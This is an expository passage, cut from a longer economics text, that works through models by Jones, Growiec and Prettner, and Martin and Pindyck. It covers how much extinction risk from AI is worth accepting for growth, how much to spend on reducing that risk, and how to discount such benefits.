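Weitzman accepted that the problem disappears if there are strong grounds to believe that total damage is limited, as when a risk threatens only a small part of a country's wealth. William Nordhaus criticised the theorem, and Weitzman responded in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was much more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

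The value-of-life approach works better for extinction than for an open-ended fall in consumption, because the worst outcome is clear. Everyone alive dies, and the loss to them is the value of their lives, which is very large but finite. Whether to also count the loss of civilisation or of later generations is a separate question.

### Charles Jones's model of growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones uses this approach to ask how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), death has a utility of zero, and a year of life at consumption c has a utility of

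u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

The constant ū makes life better than death. Jones chooses it to fit American estimates of the value of a statistical life, which scale up what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. These estimates are around $10 million, or about $250,000 for each remaining year of life, which is roughly six times yearly consumption per person. If today's consumption is 1 and γ is 2, ū has to be 7, so today's utility is 6 and cannot rise above 7 however much consumption grows.

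The function is less plausible for very poor people. With these numbers, utility reaches zero at a seventh of American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, but many people live on less and value their lives. The function is therefore better for valuing survival at today's living standards or above than for comparing near-total collapses.

In Jones's first model, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Another year of AI is worthwhile if the growth it brings exceeds the risk multiplied by v, the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption. Today v is 6, so the risk multiplied by v is 6 percent, which is less than the 10 percent growth, and society should use AI. As people get richer, v rises, and they should stop using AI when v reaches 10.

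| Gamma | Years of AI-driven growth | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

At γ = 1, v rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so it doesn't reach 10 until people are 55 times as rich. At γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when consumption is 57 percent higher. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the expected loss is 12 percent a year from the start, and society should stop at once under either value of γ. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration.

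In the second model, society faces a single risk of extinction when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
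| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, unlimited wealth justifies only a slightly larger gamble than 10 percent growth does, because utility is already close to its maximum. Halving mortality justifies a much larger gamble, because it doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does.

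Neither model allows society to reduce the risk by spending money or waiting. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while the risk can still fall. A forum post, *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, adds the option to pause. Its author reported in August 2025 that a coding error had affected the original results, and that pausing is in fact best in some cases once the code is corrected.

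### How much to spend on prevention

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that society will develop AI and asks how much it should spend to make extinction less likely. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

The baseline assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. A remaining life is worth 180 years of average consumption, γ is 2, and future generations do not count. Under these assumptions, optimal spending in the model is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. The next table shows results when one assumption changes at a time.

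| Assumption | Recommended share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| One year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Value of life halved to $5 million | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |

Across 10 million simulations with varying inputs, the average recommendation was 8.1 percent of GDP, although a third of the simulations recommended spending nothing.

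These figures, from the March 2025 version, appear to be too high because of a mismatch in units. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of consumption. In the model, this removes two thirds of the removable risk, or about 0.33 percentage points. Jones values a remaining life, after discounting and ten years of ageing, at about 120 years of consumption. The benefit is therefore about 0.4 years of consumption, and the programme would cost almost four times that.

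The calculation seems to count the effect of ten years of spending but the sacrifice of only one. If all ten years of sacrifice are included, the best level of spending in the baseline is zero, and spending becomes worthwhile only if the extinction risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. The 15.8 percent figure would be right for a risk of 10 percent, and the 8.3 percent figure for a risk of 5 percent.

Some experts do put the risk that high. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Very large spending can therefore still be justified after the correction, but only if risks of that size arrive within about a decade, rather than the 1 percent that Jones presents as conservative.

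Jones keeps γ at 2 throughout. Solving the same equation for a 10 percent risk, with the correction, gives 18 percent of GDP at γ = 1 and 14 percent at γ = 3. Gamma matters much less here than in *The A.I. Dilemma* because the value of life comes from what people pay for safety today, so γ only affects how painful it is to give up a large share of consumption. The result depends much more on how effective the spending is, and there is little evidence on that.

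Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds a high willingness to pay. With γ at 1.5, a discount rate of 3 percent and AI-driven growth of 30 percent a year, society would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid existential risk, even at the lowest expert estimates of that risk. But the calculation compares risky AI with completely safe AI, so it gives the most that safety could be worth and does not show that spending 10 percent would make AI safe.

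### Why survival has a positive beta

Jones's utility function also gives the beta of a measure that prevents extinction. Dividing the utility of a year of life by the value of an extra euro turns it into money:

money value = u(c) / c^(−γ) = ū · c^γ − c / (γ − 1)

When consumption is 1 percent higher, this value rises by

β = γ + 1/v

percent. In rich futures v is large, so beta approaches γ. The next table uses γ = 2 and Jones's figure of 6 for today's v.

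| Consumption (today = 1) | Money value of a year of life | Beta | Value of an extra euro | Money value × value of a euro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2.17 | 1 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 26 | 2.08 | 0.25 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 60 | 2.05 | 0.11 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 690 | 2.01 | 0.01 | 6.9 |

If consumption triples, people will pay ten times as much for a year of life, but each euro adds a ninth as much to welfare, so the welfare value of the year rises by only 11 percent.

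The same cancellation appears in the general discounting formula. When beta equals γ, the discount rate is

r = δ + γμ + γ²σ²/2

and expected benefits grow by γμ + γ²σ²/2 a year. Subtracting one from the other leaves only δ, the rate of impatience. Faster growth raises the discount rate and the growth of the benefit by the same amount.

Preventing extinction benefits people who are alive because the measure worked, and who consume whatever the surviving economy produces. If that economy is rich, they value their lives at more euros, so a negative beta does not follow from extinction being the worst disaster of all. A survivable disaster is different because its victims go on living in poverty, where an extra euro is worth more to them.

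As long as the analyst lets the money value of life rise with income, an AI boom therefore barely changes the value of preventing extinction, even though it can greatly reduce the value of preventing a survivable disaster.

### Using the French formulas

At a beta of 2, the official French formulas give a discount rate of 5.2 percent and benefit growth of 4.1 percent a year. The next table shows what a benefit in 25 years, valued at today's income, is worth now. The second row uses a beta equal to the committee's γ.

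| Method | Discount rate | Benefit growth | Value today of 1 euro of benefit | Same, leaving out growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta of 2 | 5.2% | 4.1% | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Beta of 2.478 | 6.2% | 5.6% | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Impatience only | 0.435% | – | 0.90 | – |

With a beta of 2, leaving out the benefit's growth reduces its estimated value to just over a third of the correct figure. Maurice and colleagues avoid this mistake for dikes, but the error is far larger here because the benefit grows much faster.

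At a beta of 2, the net rate is 1.1 percent, although in theory only the 0.435 percent rate of impatience should remain. Rounding in the official formulas explains part of the gap, since the committee's exact model gives 0.93 percent. Most of the gap arises because the committee's γ is 2.478 rather than 2. With beta at 2.478, the official formulas give a net rate of about 0.5 percent, close to the rate of impatience.

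In the example of the €250 million safety programme, suppose that 40 million people share the country's yearly consumption of €1,000 billion, and that each remaining life is worth 180 years of one person's consumption, or €4.5 million. The whole population's lives are then worth €180,000 billion. If the programme lowers the probability of extinction in year 25 by one in a million, the expected benefit is €180 million at today's income. Its present value is about €139 million at a beta of 2, but only €51 million if the analyst forgets to account for growth.

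With growth included, the programme would cover its cost if it lowered the probability of extinction by about one in 550,000, even with no other benefits. This reduction is less than a two-hundredth of the 0.05 percentage points assumed for the survivable disaster. Nobody can measure such a small change, and plausible guesses at its size could easily differ a hundredfold. Correct discounting changes the result by a factor of 2.7, so the estimate of the programme's effect matters much more.

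### Measures that change the whole economy

A discount rate based on an expected growth path suits projects too small to alter that path. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show how project-by-project appraisal can fail for larger measures. In their example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at a future date unless society prevents them, and each would halve consumption. Preventing one costs 35 percent of consumption, both today and at that date. They set γ to 2.

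A society facing both catastrophes would give up 40 percent of its consumption to prevent either one. Since this is more than either measure costs, separate appraisals would approve both.

| Catastrophes prevented | Total welfare |
|---|---|
| None | −5.00 |
| One | −4.62 |
| Both | −4.73 |

Society does best by preventing only one catastrophe. Paying for the first measure makes people poorer, so further sacrifices hurt more. They would then give up only 33 percent of their remaining consumption to prevent the second catastrophe, less than the 35 percent that prevention costs.

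In another example with three catastrophes, the first is the best one to prevent if society can prevent only one, but the best choice overall is to prevent the second and third and not the first. Governments therefore need to compare combinations of large measures, not just rank them individually and adopt them in order.

The cost of the €250 million programme is too small to change the economy's path. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP, however, would raise the welfare lost by giving up a further euro by about 41 percent at γ = 2. Jones's model includes this effect, but the official discount rates do not. The official rates also take growth as given, so they cannot show whether a country should restrict AI and accept slower growth.

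Other dangers raise the value of preventing a survivable disaster but lower the value of preventing extinction. In Martin and Pindyck's example, a second possible catastrophe raises the value of preventing the first from 33 to 40 percent of consumption, because it would leave people poorer and more in need of protection. But preventing extinction by AI is worth less if a pandemic might soon kill the same people. Jones suggests including such risks in the discount factor. A 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction from other causes would add about 0.1 percentage points to the discount rate.

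### People who would never be born

The values so far cover only people who would be alive when the disaster struck. Extinction would also prevent the births of everyone who might have lived later. Whether to count those lives is an ethical choice that cannot be settled by adjusting beta.

That choice can change the result more than any plausible beta. In Jones's spending model, adding one future generation the size of today's population raises the recommended share of GDP from 15.8 to 29.5 percent. The mismatch in units distorts the exact shares, but the increase does not depend on it. Jones values each future life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, so adding this generation triples the total value at stake.

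If all later generations count equally, the size of the loss from extinction depends on the rate of impatience, δ. With a constant population and roughly constant utility per person, humanity's future is worth 1/δ years of life for the present population. At the French committee's 0.435 percent, that is about 230 years. At 1 percent, the highest rate among the options in France Stratégie's minutes of June 2020, it is 100 years. At zero, the rate Frank Ramsey considered most defensible, the loss is again infinite.

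Giving the future more weight can favour either caution or risk-taking, depending on what AI does. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, if AI only makes people richer, the acceptable extinction risk falls towards zero as the discount rate falls. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk can exceed 90 percent, because the model adds up the extra years of life over a very long future. Someone who rejects adding up welfare this way has no reason to accept that risk.

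Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person faces the same risk in both cases. Many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, partly because extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that democratic governments should not base their policy on the value of all possible future people, because doing so could require extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They maintain that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on catastrophic risks. The high value of existing lives supports their view, but only for measures that reduce the risk enough to justify their cost. The spending assumed in Jones's baseline does not reduce the risk enough once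 the units are corrected.
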